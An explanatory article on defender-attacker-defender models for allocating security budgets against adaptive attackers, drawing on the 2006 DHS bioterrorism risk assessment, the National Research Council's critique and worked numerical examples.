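# Defender-attacker-defender analysis: allocating safeguards against an attacker who chooses the target and the weapon

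## Why an attacker who can choose changes the calculation

Defender-attacker-defender analysis is a method for deciding which safeguards to buy when money is short and the opponent can see the purchases before acting. It belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with allocating scarce resources. In the model, the defender invests, the attacker looks at the investment and picks an attack, and the defender then responds with whatever the investment made possible. Researchers have built such models for power grids, road networks and bioterrorism, among other things.

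The defender is anyone with more to protect than the budget will cover, such as a government, a company or a pipeline operator. The attacker wants to cause loss and can choose how. That choice separates the problem from ordinary safety planning. If engineers reinforce the buildings in one city, a terrorist might attack the next city instead, which an earthquake cannot do. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) found in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that private firms often confused the two cases. Insurance actuaries have studied random acts of nature for centuries, but their methods do not carry over to an opponent who watches the preparations and then aims for the most damage. A power company may check that it can still meet all demand after any single component fails, but an attacker can target several components and has no reason to prefer the ones most likely to break.

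Analysts can compare attacks by their expected damage, which is the loss from an attack averaged over its chances of success and its possible consequences. An attack that fails half the time and otherwise kills 200 people has an expected damage of 100 deaths. Damage can also be measured in money or hours without electricity. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008) used "expected damage" instead of "risk", which they found ambiguous in a conflict with two thinking sides. The average does not include the chance that the attacker chooses that attack.

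### Two targets and one safeguard

Suppose a defender has two sites to protect and expects one attack. An attack on A would cause damage of 100 and an attack on B would cause damage of 80, in whatever unit the defender uses. The budget covers one safeguard, which halves the damage at the site that gets it.

One way to value the safeguard is to ask experts how likely each attack is. If they put A at 70% and B at 30%, the expected loss with no safeguard is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94. With the safeguard at A, it is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59, so the safeguard seems to be worth 35.

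But the experts gave their 70% estimate when A was the more damaging target. With the safeguard in place, an attack on A would cause 50 units of harm and an attack on B would cause 80, so an attacker who can see this and wants to do as much harm as possible will attack B. The safeguard reduces the harm from 100 to 80, a true gain of 20. The other 15 came from assuming that the attacker would keep attacking A 70% of the time after B had become the better target.

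The move from A to B is called substitution, in which the attacker switches to another target, weapon or route after the defender has made the first one harder. It seems better to model this choice explicitly than to keep the original method and ask the experts for new odds once the safeguard is in place. The experts would need to give new odds for every purchase the defender might make, which means predicting the attacker's choice separately for each one.

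In game theory, a player's best response is the option that serves that player best, given what the other has done. The attacker's best response is to hit A if neither site is guarded, and B if A is guarded. The defender can work out the attacker's best response to every possible purchase and then choose the purchase whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as minimax. Guarding B doesn't help, because the attacker still hits A for the full 100. Guarding A reduces the worst outcome to 80, so the defender guards A. The defender has to work out the attacker's later choice first, because the value of a purchase depends on how the attacker responds to it.

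This analysis treats the game as zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Real attackers may want publicity, or revenge on one particular target, so their gains need not match the defender's losses. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, kept the assumption because dropping it would have required them to infer the attacker's true objective, probably from expert beliefs that nobody can validate.

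Planning for the worst attack is also prudent. For any given purchase, an attacker with odd aims or bad information can cause no more damage than the minimax figure, here 80, provided that the defender has listed all the attacks and estimated their damage correctly. If the attacker misjudges the sites and hits the guarded A, for example, the loss is 50. But because 80 is a ceiling rather than a forecast, a defender who minimises it can pass over a purchase that would have done better against the actual attacker.

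### The third move

Some problems need only the two moves described so far, the defender's and the attacker's. In an example from the 2006 infrastructure paper, a city has fewer security teams than subway stations, and a terrorist group sends its own teams to attack several stations at once. A guarded station is invulnerable and each station has a known value, so the city should guard the most valuable ones. The calculation does not include anything the city does after the attack.

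A vaccine stockpile helps only after an attack, when the defender can distribute the vaccine and inoculate people who might otherwise fall ill. This is an example of mitigation, which is anything the defender does after an attack to reduce its damage, using means bought beforehand. Brown and colleagues contrast the stockpile with vaccinating doctors and emergency workers in advance, which lowers the damage of an attack without any further decision. The stockpile needs a last move by the defender, who must also pay for aircraft to carry the vaccine and staff to administer it.

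In the example, A and B could also be cities, and the attack could be the release of a pathogen. The same money would then buy either the safeguard at one city or a central stock of vaccine that would be sent to whichever city the attacker strikes, reducing the loss there by 30.

| Purchase | Final loss if the attacker picks A | Final loss if the attacker picks B | Worst case | Average at fixed odds of 70% and 30% |
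|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 100 | 94 |
| Safeguard at A | 50 | 80 | 80 | 59 |
| Safeguard at B | 100 | 40 | 100 | 82 |
| Central vaccine stock | 70 | 50 | 70 | 64 |

The analyst fills in the last row by working backward from the final move, in which the defender ships the stock to whichever of A or B was attacked. The analyst next considers the attacker, who compares 70 at A with 50 at B and picks A. Finally, the analyst compares the purchases. The stock is the better purchase because its worst case is 70, compared with 80 for the safeguard at A.

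Fixed odds instead favor the safeguard at A, with an expected loss of 59 against 64 for the vaccine. Here, assuming fixed odds not only inflates the safeguard's benefit but also leads the defender to buy the wrong thing. If the attacker would strike A whatever the defender bought, the safeguard would be the better purchase, with a loss of 50 against 70, so the right choice depends on whether the attacker would switch targets. A planner who considered only the first two moves would make a different mistake, entering losses of 100 and 80 for the vaccine, the same as for buying nothing.

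The stock is also valuable partly because the defender can wait until after the attack to decide where to send it. If the defender had to send it to A before the attack, the losses would be 70 at A and 80 at B, and the attacker would choose B. Brown and colleagues' 2008 paper gives two cases that show when waiting matters. If the attacker loads a pathogen into a truck and the defender then decides whether to set up roadblocks, the order of these decisions may not matter much, since a roadblock works against the truck whatever it carries. But committing a vaccine before anyone knows which pathogen has been released is plainly a bad idea.

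*Designing Response Supply Chain Against Bioattacks*, a later study, uses the same sequence. The defender first places stocks of medical countermeasures and builds the capacity to dispense them, then the attacker moves, and then the defender adjusts the shipments.

In infrastructure, the last move is usually to keep operating with what remains. The operator of a damaged grid sends power through the surviving lines, and drivers find another way around a broken bridge. The value of any one component is hard to state because it depends on which others still work.

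Brown and colleagues analysed a hypothetical grid of 69 power lines that engineers use for testing. The attacker could destroy four lines, and the defender could make eight invulnerable. With no defence, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour in unmet demand. The best defence protected only two of the four lines hit in that attack and reduced the cost to about $421,000 an hour. The attacker's best response left the other two alone, because attacking different lines now did more damage. A planner might sensibly decide to protect all four lines first and then spend the rest of the budget as well as possible, but the worst attack would then cost about $538,000 an hour, almost 28% more than under the best defence. We can't tell from one small test grid how large this penalty usually is. Brown and colleagues suspected that it would be larger in practice, because a planner who follows this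 rule of thumb probably won't spend the rest of the budget perfectly.

### Targets, weapons and routes

A and B have stood for sites and then cities, but they could also be two pathogens that the attacker might release in the same city, with a vaccine against one of them as the safeguard. The arithmetic would be the same. The attacker chooses among attack options, each a combination of target, weapon and route with its own column of damages. Switching from one pathogen to another is the same kind of move as switching from an airport to a railway station.

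Safeguards differ in how many of the attacker's options they change, and one that changes few leaves the attacker many alternatives. A fence affects attacks on one site with any weapon, while a vaccine affects attacks with one pathogen on any city. Some measures have a broader effect. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) distinguishes the protection of single sites from border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites at once if they succeed.

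### When the attacker cannot see the choice

So far the attacker has known where the safeguard is. Suppose instead that it is a patrol, which the defender can move each night without anyone seeing. The defender could then use a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with set probabilities. If the patrol is at A with probability two-thirds and at B with probability one-third, the expected loss is 66.7 whichever target the attacker picks, compared with 80 for a visible guard at A. Attackers can also use mixed strategies, and may have reason to when the defender must choose a response without knowing exactly which attack has occurred.

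The advantage disappears if the attacker can see the posting before choosing. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker will see the large purchases the method usually deals with, because a government cannot hide spending on that scale from its taxpayers, and so cannot hide it from terrorists. The result is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing.

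"Zero-sum" describes a game's payoffs and "Stackelberg" describes its order of play, so a game can be both. *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) describes its models as Stackelberg games "as opposed to two-person, zero-sum games", even though they have a single quantity that one player tries to raise and the other to lower. The contrast is about what the players see before they choose. In the textbook two-person game, neither player sees the other's choice beforehand, while in a Stackelberg game the second player sees the first player's choice.

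A defender who moves first in plain view is at a disadvantage, as the difference between 80 and 66.7 shows, but tends to face a simpler problem. In Blotto games, two players divide their forces among several fronts at the same moment, and many of these games have only very complicated mixed strategies as solutions. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* studies a game in which the defender must divide resources among sites before the attacker decides where to strike, and this game always has a very simple solution.

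### From railways to homeland security

The method began with the United States as the attacker and railwaymen as the people who would adapt. In 1955 T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross, a retired general, wrote a secret report for the US Air Force on where to cut the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Schrijver (2002) examined the report in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*, after the Pentagon declassified it at his request. Harris and Ross reduced the network to 105 links and found a bottleneck with a capacity of 163,000 tons, also the most the whole network could carry from the Soviet Union to its satellites. They warned that specialists tended to picture a railway as a set of separate through lines. Even if bombers disabled every one of those lines, railwaymen might still send the traffic by another route.

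Alderson and colleagues regard the railway study as a special case of the two-move attacker-defender model, in which an attacker strikes a system and its operator then runs what is left as well as possible. They place it in a long line of work on interdiction, which includes problems such as lengthening the shortest route through an enemy's network or reducing the flow through it. They note that Danskin's min-max models are similar but allow only continuous quantities, not all-or-nothing choices. For decades hardly anyone used this mathematics to look for weak points in their own country's systems.

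That changed after the attacks of September 2001, in large part through researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. They created the three-move model by adding the defender's investment before the two existing moves. They also had students, who were military officers, play the attacker against real infrastructure using only public information. The group counted about 70 such case studies in 2006 and more than 150 exercises by 2011.

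Military planners have long experience in judging which attack an enemy is likely to choose. Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that homeland-security planners had no such experience and should therefore prepare for what was possible rather than what somebody judged likely. The 2008 paper applied this argument to biological attack, in reply to a 2006 US bioterrorism assessment that had assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions.

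## Deciding whether to treat the attack as a choice or as a probability

An analyst comparing safeguards must first decide how to represent the attacker. The analyst can model the attack as a choice, which requires estimating the damage from each attack and judging what the attacker wants, or as a probability, which requires estimating how likely each attack is. The 2006 US bioterrorism assessment used probabilities, and the dispute that followed is still a good guide to when each approach makes sense.

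The US Department of Homeland Security completed the assessment in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, to review it. The Council published its review in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*.

### How the 2006 assessment worked

The department wanted to rank 28 biological agents by the risk each posed in terrorists' hands. Battelle, a research contractor, built the model as an event tree, a diagram of successive events in which every branch has a fixed probability. Engineers had used the same approach to study accidents at nuclear power plants. Each path through the tree is one scenario, in which terrorists might choose a target, choose an agent, obtain it, escape detection and release it. For each path, the analyst multiplies together all the probabilities and the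 expected deaths, then adds up the results for each agent.

The department's tree had 17 stages. The Council added an eighteenth, for the consequences, when it redrew the tree in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of its review. Twelve of the original 17 stages were terrorists' decisions, and the other five were opportunities for the authorities to stop or detect the attack. The model assigned probabilities to both kinds of stage. It gave terrorists a probability of choosing each type of target, much as a model of a power plant gives a pump a probability of failing.

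Experts, most of whom worked for Battelle, supplied these probabilities. Slides in the Department of Homeland Security's *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), a file of documents the department assembled to rebut the Council, show how they estimated the odds of terrorists choosing each agent. Intelligence specialists roughly ranked the agents by how likely terrorists were to select them, based mainly on familiarity. Battelle then scored the agents on ease of acquisition, lethality and stability. The model multiplied the two sets of scores, with exponents of 0.6 for the specialists and 0.4 for Battelle. An agent's lethality therefore affected the odds that terrorists would choose it, but those odds would stay the same if the country later bought a vaccine, unless somebody asked the experts again.

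### The Council's objection

The National Research Council concluded that for decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the example of sites A and B, the experts supplied the 70% probability of an attack on A as an input, whereas the analysis worked out the attacker's switch to B from the damage figures.

The Council had two main reasons for wanting this. First, to say how likely terrorists are to make a particular choice, an expert has to think through the terrorists' whole decision, including the alternatives and what each would achieve. The Council thought this would be very difficult for such a large tree, and it saw no evidence that the experts had done it. Second, the probabilities stayed fixed when the facts changed. If scientists found that an agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the model would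 raise the expected deaths from an attack but not the probability that terrorists would use it.

The department's reporting made its results even harder to use for choosing safeguards. It scaled the average risks of the 28 agents to add up to one and did not disclose the divisor. The Council imagined a set of cheap detectors and rapid quarantine measures that cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. None of the reported figures would have changed, so nobody could have used them to decide whether the measures were worth buying.

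The Council also found mathematical errors, including one in the expected number of repeat attacks. The department admitted that error had inflated the estimated risk from every agent, but said it probably hadn't affected the ranking. Fixing all these errors would not settle the disagreement about how to model terrorists.

### Three ways to model the terrorists' decisions

The Council offered three alternatives in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, a later chapter of the review. The simplest keeps most of the event tree but turns the terrorists' moves into decisions. At each decision, the terrorists choose the branch with the highest expected damage. The defender's moves remain random events, because the terrorists can't be sure what the defender will do.

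Another is the defender-attacker-defender model, in which the defender's purchases are also decisions. The Council included a version that Brown, Carlyle and Wood wrote for bioterrorism.

The remaining alternative uses game theory but allows for errors in the damage estimates. If the estimates are 100 for attack A and 98 for attack B, a model that always picks the worst attack will pick A, even though a tiny error could reverse the order. To avoid this, the analyst draws the uncertain figures at random many times, solves the game for each draw, and counts how often each option is best. The Council liked that this method does not overlook threats almost as bad as the worst one, but noted that it could not yet be used to divide a budget among several defences.

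In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, the statistician David Banks makes clear that members of the reviewing committee had developed all three methods. Banks sat on the committee and co-developed the method that uses random draws. He believed that none of the three fully solved the problem but that each was better than the department's model.

The Council made a fairly modest recommendation, that the department explore these models in addition to event trees. It objected to relying exclusively on experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions. It said the new models would give a conservative estimate of risk by assuming that terrorists plan their attacks around the defences, but it did not claim that they would predict what terrorists would do.

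### The case for attack probabilities

The department commissioned a reply from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a centre for research on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California. They began with a common definition of risk:

risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequence

Researchers often call these three terms threat, vulnerability and consequence. Vulnerability times consequence gives the expected damage if an attack happens, and multiplying that by threat gives the risk. An attack with a 10% chance of happening and an expected damage of 100 deaths therefore carries a risk of 10 deaths. The two sides were arguing about the threat term.

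Ezell and von Winterfeldt agreed that attack probabilities depend on the defences and shift over time, but they saw no fundamental difference between estimating the chance of an attack and estimating the chance that a dam will fail. Every probability depends on some set of conditions. An engineer's estimate for a dam depends on the dam's present state, and it is still useful even though a repair would change it. Analysts can likewise estimate the odds of an attack given the present defences, and again for each new defence they are considering.

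This fixes the problem with sites A and B. Suppose the experts think that a safeguard at A would lower the chance of an attack there from 70% to 30%. The expected loss with the safeguard is then 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 80 = 71, not the 59 given by the old odds. The central vaccine stock leaves A as the more damaging target, so the experts might keep the odds at 70% for A and 30% for B if the defender buys it, for an expected loss of 64. The defender now buys the vaccine, which is also the minimax choice. The safeguard would be better only if the chance of an attack on A stayed above about 53%.

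Asking the experts for new odds is practical for two or three purchases but not for thousands of possible combinations. An attacker has also probably studied the target closely and might have found a weakness that the experts missed. Their odds could then be a poor guide to what the attacker will do, even if they fairly summarize everything the experts know.

On the other hand, attack probabilities can reflect evidence that a search for the worst attack leaves out. Ezell and von Winterfeldt thought these probabilities were by far the hardest of the three terms to estimate, since they depend on terrorists' motives, intentions and capabilities. But intelligence agencies collect information on these things, and relative likelihoods are easier to judge than absolute ones. An expert may have no idea how likely a radiological attack is over the next ten years, yet be fairly confident that it is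 more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out. A defender using minimax would prepare for the nuclear attack if it did more damage, unless the analyst had ruled it out as beyond the terrorists' means.

Probabilities can also account for attackers who don't know about a safeguard, or who give up because of it. For example, Ezell and von Winterfeldt expected equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles to strongly deter terrorists from using those weapons. The minimax calculation for A and B assumes that there will be an attack, so it leaves out the benefit of deterrence. However, terrorists who give up on missiles might use a bomb instead, and the experts would have to reassess the odds of that too.

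The department's file also reports a poll of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees are useful for studying terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using such methods alone and wanted to add others. The poll is weak support for the 2006 assessment, because the specialists answered a question about event trees in general and may not have been familiar with the assessment. It also hardly contradicts the Council, which, like Bier and Haimes, wanted to add other methods.

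### Four combinations

The two sides agreed that defences affect what attackers do, but disagreed about whether to estimate that effect by modelling the attacker's decision or by asking experts again. An analyst can treat the attacker's moves and the defender's moves each as either random events or decisions, which gives four combinations.

| | Attacker's moves are random events | Attacker's moves are decisions |
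|---|---|---|
| **Defender's moves are random events** | The 2006 event tree | The Council's tree in which terrorists choose the most damaging branch |
| **Defender's moves are decisions** | A decision tree with new attack odds for each purchase | The defender-attacker-defender model and other games |

The 2006 tree put probabilities on the government's own actions as well as the terrorists'. This might be adequate for ranking dangers under present policy, but it is an odd way to help a government choose its policy. The tree in which only the terrorists make decisions has a similar limitation, because it finds the worst attack against the current defences and the analyst has to run it again after each change. For choosing safeguards, the main comparison is therefore between the two options in the bottom row.

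### What the department did next

In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the department promised that later assessments would include all the Council's "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. For the 2008 assessment, it had already planned to use a wider range of experts and to ask them about targets and agents in both orders, since terrorists might choose either one first.

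The department also changed how it presented the results. It said that the 2008 assessment gave each agent's share of the total risk, as a committee member had recommended. But the new measure has the same defect as the old one, since cutting the deaths from every agent to a third would leave all the shares unchanged. Better experts and clearer questions might improve the probability estimates, but the estimates still wouldn't change when the government buys safeguards.

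There is less evidence about the assessments after that. *Risk Informed Investment Decisions for Bioterrorist Threats* (Guzman, 2012), a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, described the department's method as a probability tree. Its source was the Council's 2008 review, so it is weak evidence of what the department was doing by 2012. That year, *Using plural modeling for predicting decisions made by adaptive adversaries* (Buede, Mahoney, Ezell and colleagues, 2012) still described the likelihood of terrorists' decisions as a significant problem for risk assessments around the world.

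### Both methods on the same decision

Banks works through a comparison from the US debate over smallpox in 2002 and 2003. The government was considering four defences, from stockpiling vaccine to inoculating almost everyone. The vaccine kills between one and three people per million, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised against widespread inoculation.

Banks and others at the Food and Drug Administration asked experts to estimate the costs of each defence under no attack, a minor attack and a major attack. They then drew 100 sets of costs at random from the experts' ranges. For each set, they found the minimax defence and the defence with the lowest expected cost. To calculate expected costs, they used different attack probabilities for each defence, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommend. They put the chance of a minor attack at 4% and a major attack at 1% with only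 a stockpile, and at 0.9% and 0.1% with mass inoculation.

The table shows one of the random draws, in billions of dollars. The last two columns apply two sets of attack odds from the exercise to these costs.

| Defence | No attack | Minor attack | Major attack | Expected cost, low odds of attack | Expected cost, high odds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 1.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 2.37 | 7.24 |
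| Also increase surveillance | 2.7 | 5.6 | 15.1 | 2.86 | 3.76 |
| Also inoculate first responders | 2.7 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 2.85 | 3.50 |
| Inoculate almost everyone | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.41 | 2.53 |

Mass inoculation is the minimax choice in this draw, because its worst case is $4.4 billion and the next lowest is $11.6 billion. With low odds of attack, the stockpile has the lowest expected cost by a small margin. Over all 100 draws, the stockpile had the lowest expected cost 99 times but was the minimax choice only 13 times. Mass inoculation was the minimax choice 39 times, more than any other defence.

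Banks then looked for attack odds that would bring the two methods' results closer together. He had to raise the chance of some smallpox attack under a stockpile from 5% to 30%, and raise the odds for the other defences too. Each of the four options then had the lowest expected cost in some draws. Inoculating first responders did so most often, in 40 draws, and mass inoculation did so in only 16. The overall pattern was more similar, but the option that came out best most often still differed between the two methods.

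The exercise shows how much can depend on the method, even when both methods start from the same cost estimates. We can't tell from it which defence was right, because no intelligence analyst supplied the attack odds, the managers did not allow Banks to consider having no stockpile, and the experts' guesses about the economic cost of an attack dominated the figures.

### Choosing a method

The decision depends mostly on whether the attacker will see the safeguard before choosing. If so, the old attack odds no longer apply, and the analyst should either model the choice or get new odds. The Council remarked that anyone could quickly build a profile of some of the department's efforts from the web and the press. If the safeguard is secret, such as a hidden detector, the attacker can't respond to it in advance, and the existing odds are a reasonable place to start. They may need revising after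 an attack reveals the safeguard. The Council expected any detected attack to change all the probabilities in the 2006 tree.

The analyst should also ask how easily the attacker can switch. Someone planning to leave a bomb in one railway station can probably use another, while a group that has spent years learning to produce one pathogen may have no quick alternative. If switching is easy, it is safer to model the attack as a choice. If it is hard, a safeguard against the expected attack may be worth nearly as much as it would be if the odds were fixed. With A and B, the defender only needs to judge whether the attacker is more or less than 53% likely to stay with A.

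That judgement depends on the quality of the intelligence. The department said that probabilities from the intelligence community and other experts typically came with wide ranges. If the experts' range for an attack on A runs from 30% to 80%, it supports either answer and can't settle the purchase. But ignoring intelligence is also a problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, made the opposite criticism to the Council's, that the department gave little consideration to what was known about adversaries' intentions and capabilities.

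Intelligence also goes out of date. Guzman suggested using current attack odds to decide which medicines to buy for the coming year, but giving every agent and adversary equal odds when planning research that could take decades. In Guzman's invented data, switching to equal odds changed which agent took priority. Equal odds are still fixed, however, so they do not show how an attacker would respond to the new technology. For a visible investment that will last for decades, a model in which the attacker chooses is probably the better starting point.

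When these considerations conflict and the purchase is expensive, it makes sense to run both methods. If both lead to the same purchase, the defender can make it without settling how the attacker thinks. If they lead to different purchases, the analyst can find the probability of attack at which the answer changes and judge whether it is believable. In the smallpox exercise, the stockpile stopped having the lower expected cost in most draws between a 5% and a 30% chance of attack. An intelligence analyst who could not give an exact probability might still have been able to say which of those figures was closer.

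## Listing the defences, the attacks and the responses

An analyst who models the attack as a choice has to list what each side can do and estimate the damage from every combination before solving the model. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) shows how to do this in a model of bioterrorism. The defender buys safeguards, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Neither side fully controls the events between these decisions, such as whether the attack works, whether anybody detects it in time and how much harm it does. The model assigns probabilities to these events but not to the attacker's decisions.

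The purpose is to find the risk under present defences and then how much each investment would reduce it. Parnell and colleagues demonstrated the model on invented data, so a government can't use their results to choose which safeguards to buy.

### The defender and the packages

The model has one defender with one budget, and the analyst must decide whose budget it is. The National Research Council described the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 as a case where security depended on several organisations. In Malta, terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb with an airline that had minimal security. The bag went through Frankfurt to London, and neither airport inspected it because each assumed that somebody in Malta had. A model that treated all three airports as one defender might recommend better screening in Malta, but the airline there would pay for it while passengers leaving London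 got much of the benefit. If nobody controls the whole budget, it is probably better to model one organisation and treat the others' security as given.

The analyst then groups the possible investments into packages, because investments affect each other's value. The defender buys exactly one package. Suppose terrorists can choose between two biological agents, X and Y. They have a 50% chance of producing and releasing X, and a 20% chance with Y, which is harder to make. Without treatment, X would kill 1,000 people and Y would kill 3,000. The authorities have a 50% chance of detecting either release in time to treat people, and better detectors would raise that to 90%. If they detect it in time, a stock of the right medicine would cut the deaths to a fifth.

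With medicine for X in stock, the expected damage from an attempt with X is 0.5 × (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 300 deaths. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| Package | Expected deaths, agent X | Expected deaths, agent Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Better detectors | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Medicine for X | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Medicine for Y | 500 | 360 | 500 |
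| Both medicines | 300 | 360 | 360 |
| Both medicines and better detectors | 140 | 168 | 168 |

Better detectors alone save nobody, because there is no medicine to hand out. Added to both medicines, they reduce the worst case from 360 deaths to 168. An analyst who valued each investment separately and added up the results would miss this benefit.

The number of combinations doubles with each new investment, so ten investments give 1,024. Many of these make no sense or cost too much. In the Council's example, the government could buy 100 million doses of either of two anthrax vaccines, but no combination would include both. In their 2008 bioterrorism model, Brown and colleagues start with three investments costing 2, 3 and 5 units. They keep six of the eight possible combinations because logic or politics might rule out the other two. A budget below 8 units excludes one more.

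A defence that comes in several sizes needs a list entry for each size worth considering. Brown and colleagues expect a typical defence to do little at first, then improve quickly as spending rises, and finally level off. If the list has only a small version, the defence may look useless even though a larger version would work well.

For each package, the analyst also lists the responses it makes possible and the staff, transport and supplies each would use. Brown and colleagues assume that the benefits of separate responses add up, with the total capped at the damage. This can exaggerate the benefit. If antibiotics and a vaccine would each save 300 of the same 500 people, the sum is 600. The cap reduces it to 500, which still credits the two responses with saving everyone.

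### A list of attacks short enough to estimate

The 2006 bioterrorism assessment shows how quickly a list of attacks can grow. It covered eight types of target, 28 agents and nine ways of spreading an agent. Those three choices alone give up to 2,016 attack options, or 12,096 damage estimates if six packages are compared. With the other stages included, the full tree could in theory have had about ten billion paths. Many paths ended early, for instance when terrorists failed to make the agent, but the largest tree for a single agent still had 192,928 scenarios.

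Brown and colleagues recommend a shorter and less detailed list, with a damage estimate for each attack under each package. They say that anyone who can't produce these estimates should not be doing risk analysis. An entry may cover a class of agents, including engineered ones that nobody has made yet, although estimates for those will be rough.

The analyst can reasonably merge two attacks if every package would affect them about equally. If the defender is choosing between vaccines, the analyst has to keep the pathogens separate but may be able to treat a theatre and a railway station as one kind of target. The analyst has to list those sites separately if the defender is instead choosing which one to guard, but might then be able to merge the pathogens.

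An entry that merges several attacks should list the highest damage among them. If one attack would cause 90 units of damage and another 30, the average is 60, but an attacker who can choose between them will cause 90.

### Marking what is chance and what is choice

Brown and colleagues identified who controlled each of the 18 stages of the 2006 tree. Consecutive decisions by the same side can count as one, because nothing happens between them that would give that side a reason to reconsider. Combining them reduced the tree to four turns for each side, followed by a chance event that determines the consequences.

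| Terrorists decide | Authorities can then |
|---|---|
| How often to attack, the target, the agent, how to spread it and how to acquire it | Stop the acquisition |
| Where and how to produce and process the agent | Stop production |
| How to transport and store it | Stop the transport or the attack itself |
| Whether to attack repeatedly | Detect the attack |

Detection is a defender's action in this scheme, whereas Parnell and colleagues treat it as uncertain. Both are partly right, because the defender chooses whether to buy a detector, but whether it raises the alarm on a given day is a matter of chance, with a probability that depends on which attack the terrorists chose. The analyst should enter the purchase as a decision and the alarm as a chance event.

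Four turns each are still too many for the solution methods Brown and colleagues had. They proposed letting both sides split their effort among several options, so that all the terrorists' moves can be combined into one stage and all the authorities' later moves into another. The Council wrote that this involves "no loss in generality", but that is true only if the analyst assumes that terrorists can split their effort. Real terrorists may have to commit to one agent, and Brown and colleagues warned that the simplified model could greatly overstate what terrorists can do. There is also good reason to keep two of the terrorists' moves separate when an investment, such as better surveillance of laboratories, works between them.

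Marking a choice as chance can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them, Parnell said, according to a press release published by Newswise (2009). Both effects appear in the example of X and Y. If experts put the odds of an attempt with X at 80%, then with no new defences X contributes 400 expected deaths and Y only 120, for a total of 520, and X ranks first. But terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would choose Y, with an expected 600 deaths. The underestimate is partly built into the comparison, since an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Fixed odds understate the real risk only if real attackers choose in roughly this way.

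### What each side sees

The analyst must also decide what the attacker knows before choosing a target and weapon. Analysts usually assume that the attacker sees the package and can work out the responses it allows. If the attacker sees a new vaccine plant but doesn't know the plan for distributing the vaccine, the two sides will use different damage figures. Brown and colleagues note that models with this kind of difference are harder to solve.

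An analyst can easily forget to consider what the defender knows at the last move. In a numerical example from Brown and colleagues, one package of defences leaves three possible attacks, with damage of 6, 8 and 7. The defender has two responses. One reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 each, and the other reduces the damage from only the second, by 2. A defender who knows which of these two attacks has happened can reduce its damage to 6. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender can't identify the attack precisely and has to divide effort between the responses, which leaves damage of 6.5 from either attack. Knowing which attack has happened is therefore worth 0.5, and an analyst who assumes that knowledge without budgeting for it will overrate the package.

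### The measure of damage

Brown and colleagues let the defender measure damage by the average number of deaths, the 95th percentile or any other metric. The 95th percentile is the number of deaths that an attempt would exceed at most 5% of the time, so it gives more weight to disasters than the average does.

The choice between the average and the 95th percentile can change which investments look worthwhile. In the example, buying both medicines reduces the worst average from 600 deaths to 360. But an attempt with Y still has a 10% chance of killing 3,000 people, because the terrorists succeed 20% of the time and the authorities detect the release too late in half of those cases. The 95th percentile therefore stays at 3,000. Adding better detectors cuts the chance of 3,000 deaths to 2%, which lowers the 95th percentile to 600.

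The measure also determines which attacks the model can find. If it includes only human deaths, an attack that destroys crops has zero damage and the modelled attacker will never choose it. The Council recommended keeping deaths and illness as the main measure but adding economic, environmental and agricultural losses. To combine these in one figure, somebody has to decide how much money is equivalent to a death, and it is better to write that judgement down.

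The Council thought the zero-sum assumption fitted al-Qaeda, citing a captured training manual, but acknowledged that other terrorists might have different priorities.

### What to ask the experts

Brown and colleagues advise asking experts what resources and capabilities each side has and how quickly various activities would use them up. An expert might estimate how many trained people a group has, how long they would take to produce an agent and what equipment they would need. These estimates become limits in the model, which then calculates the attacker's choice. For example, a group with four technicians can't run a process that needs six, and a group with money for one production line can't prepare two agents at once.

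The experts consulted for the 2006 assessment had apparently reasoned in much the same way. They explained their probabilities by describing capabilities, but then converted these judgements into a few classes, such as 0.2 for "not likely", 0.5 for "likely" and 0.8 for "very likely". The conversion discarded most of what they knew. Two groups with very different laboratories could both be rated 0.5, and nobody could tell from that number what would change if one group lost its equipment.

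Experts still have to supply probabilities for the chance events. Parnell and colleagues kept this role for conventional risk analysis, which they considered important for assessing adversaries' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks. If the government buys a vaccine, that changes the chance that a group will choose a particular agent, but not the chance that a group with certain equipment can produce a usable batch of it. The Council also suggested asking experts for a single probability for each event, instead of a distribution of possible probabilities as in the 2006 assessment.

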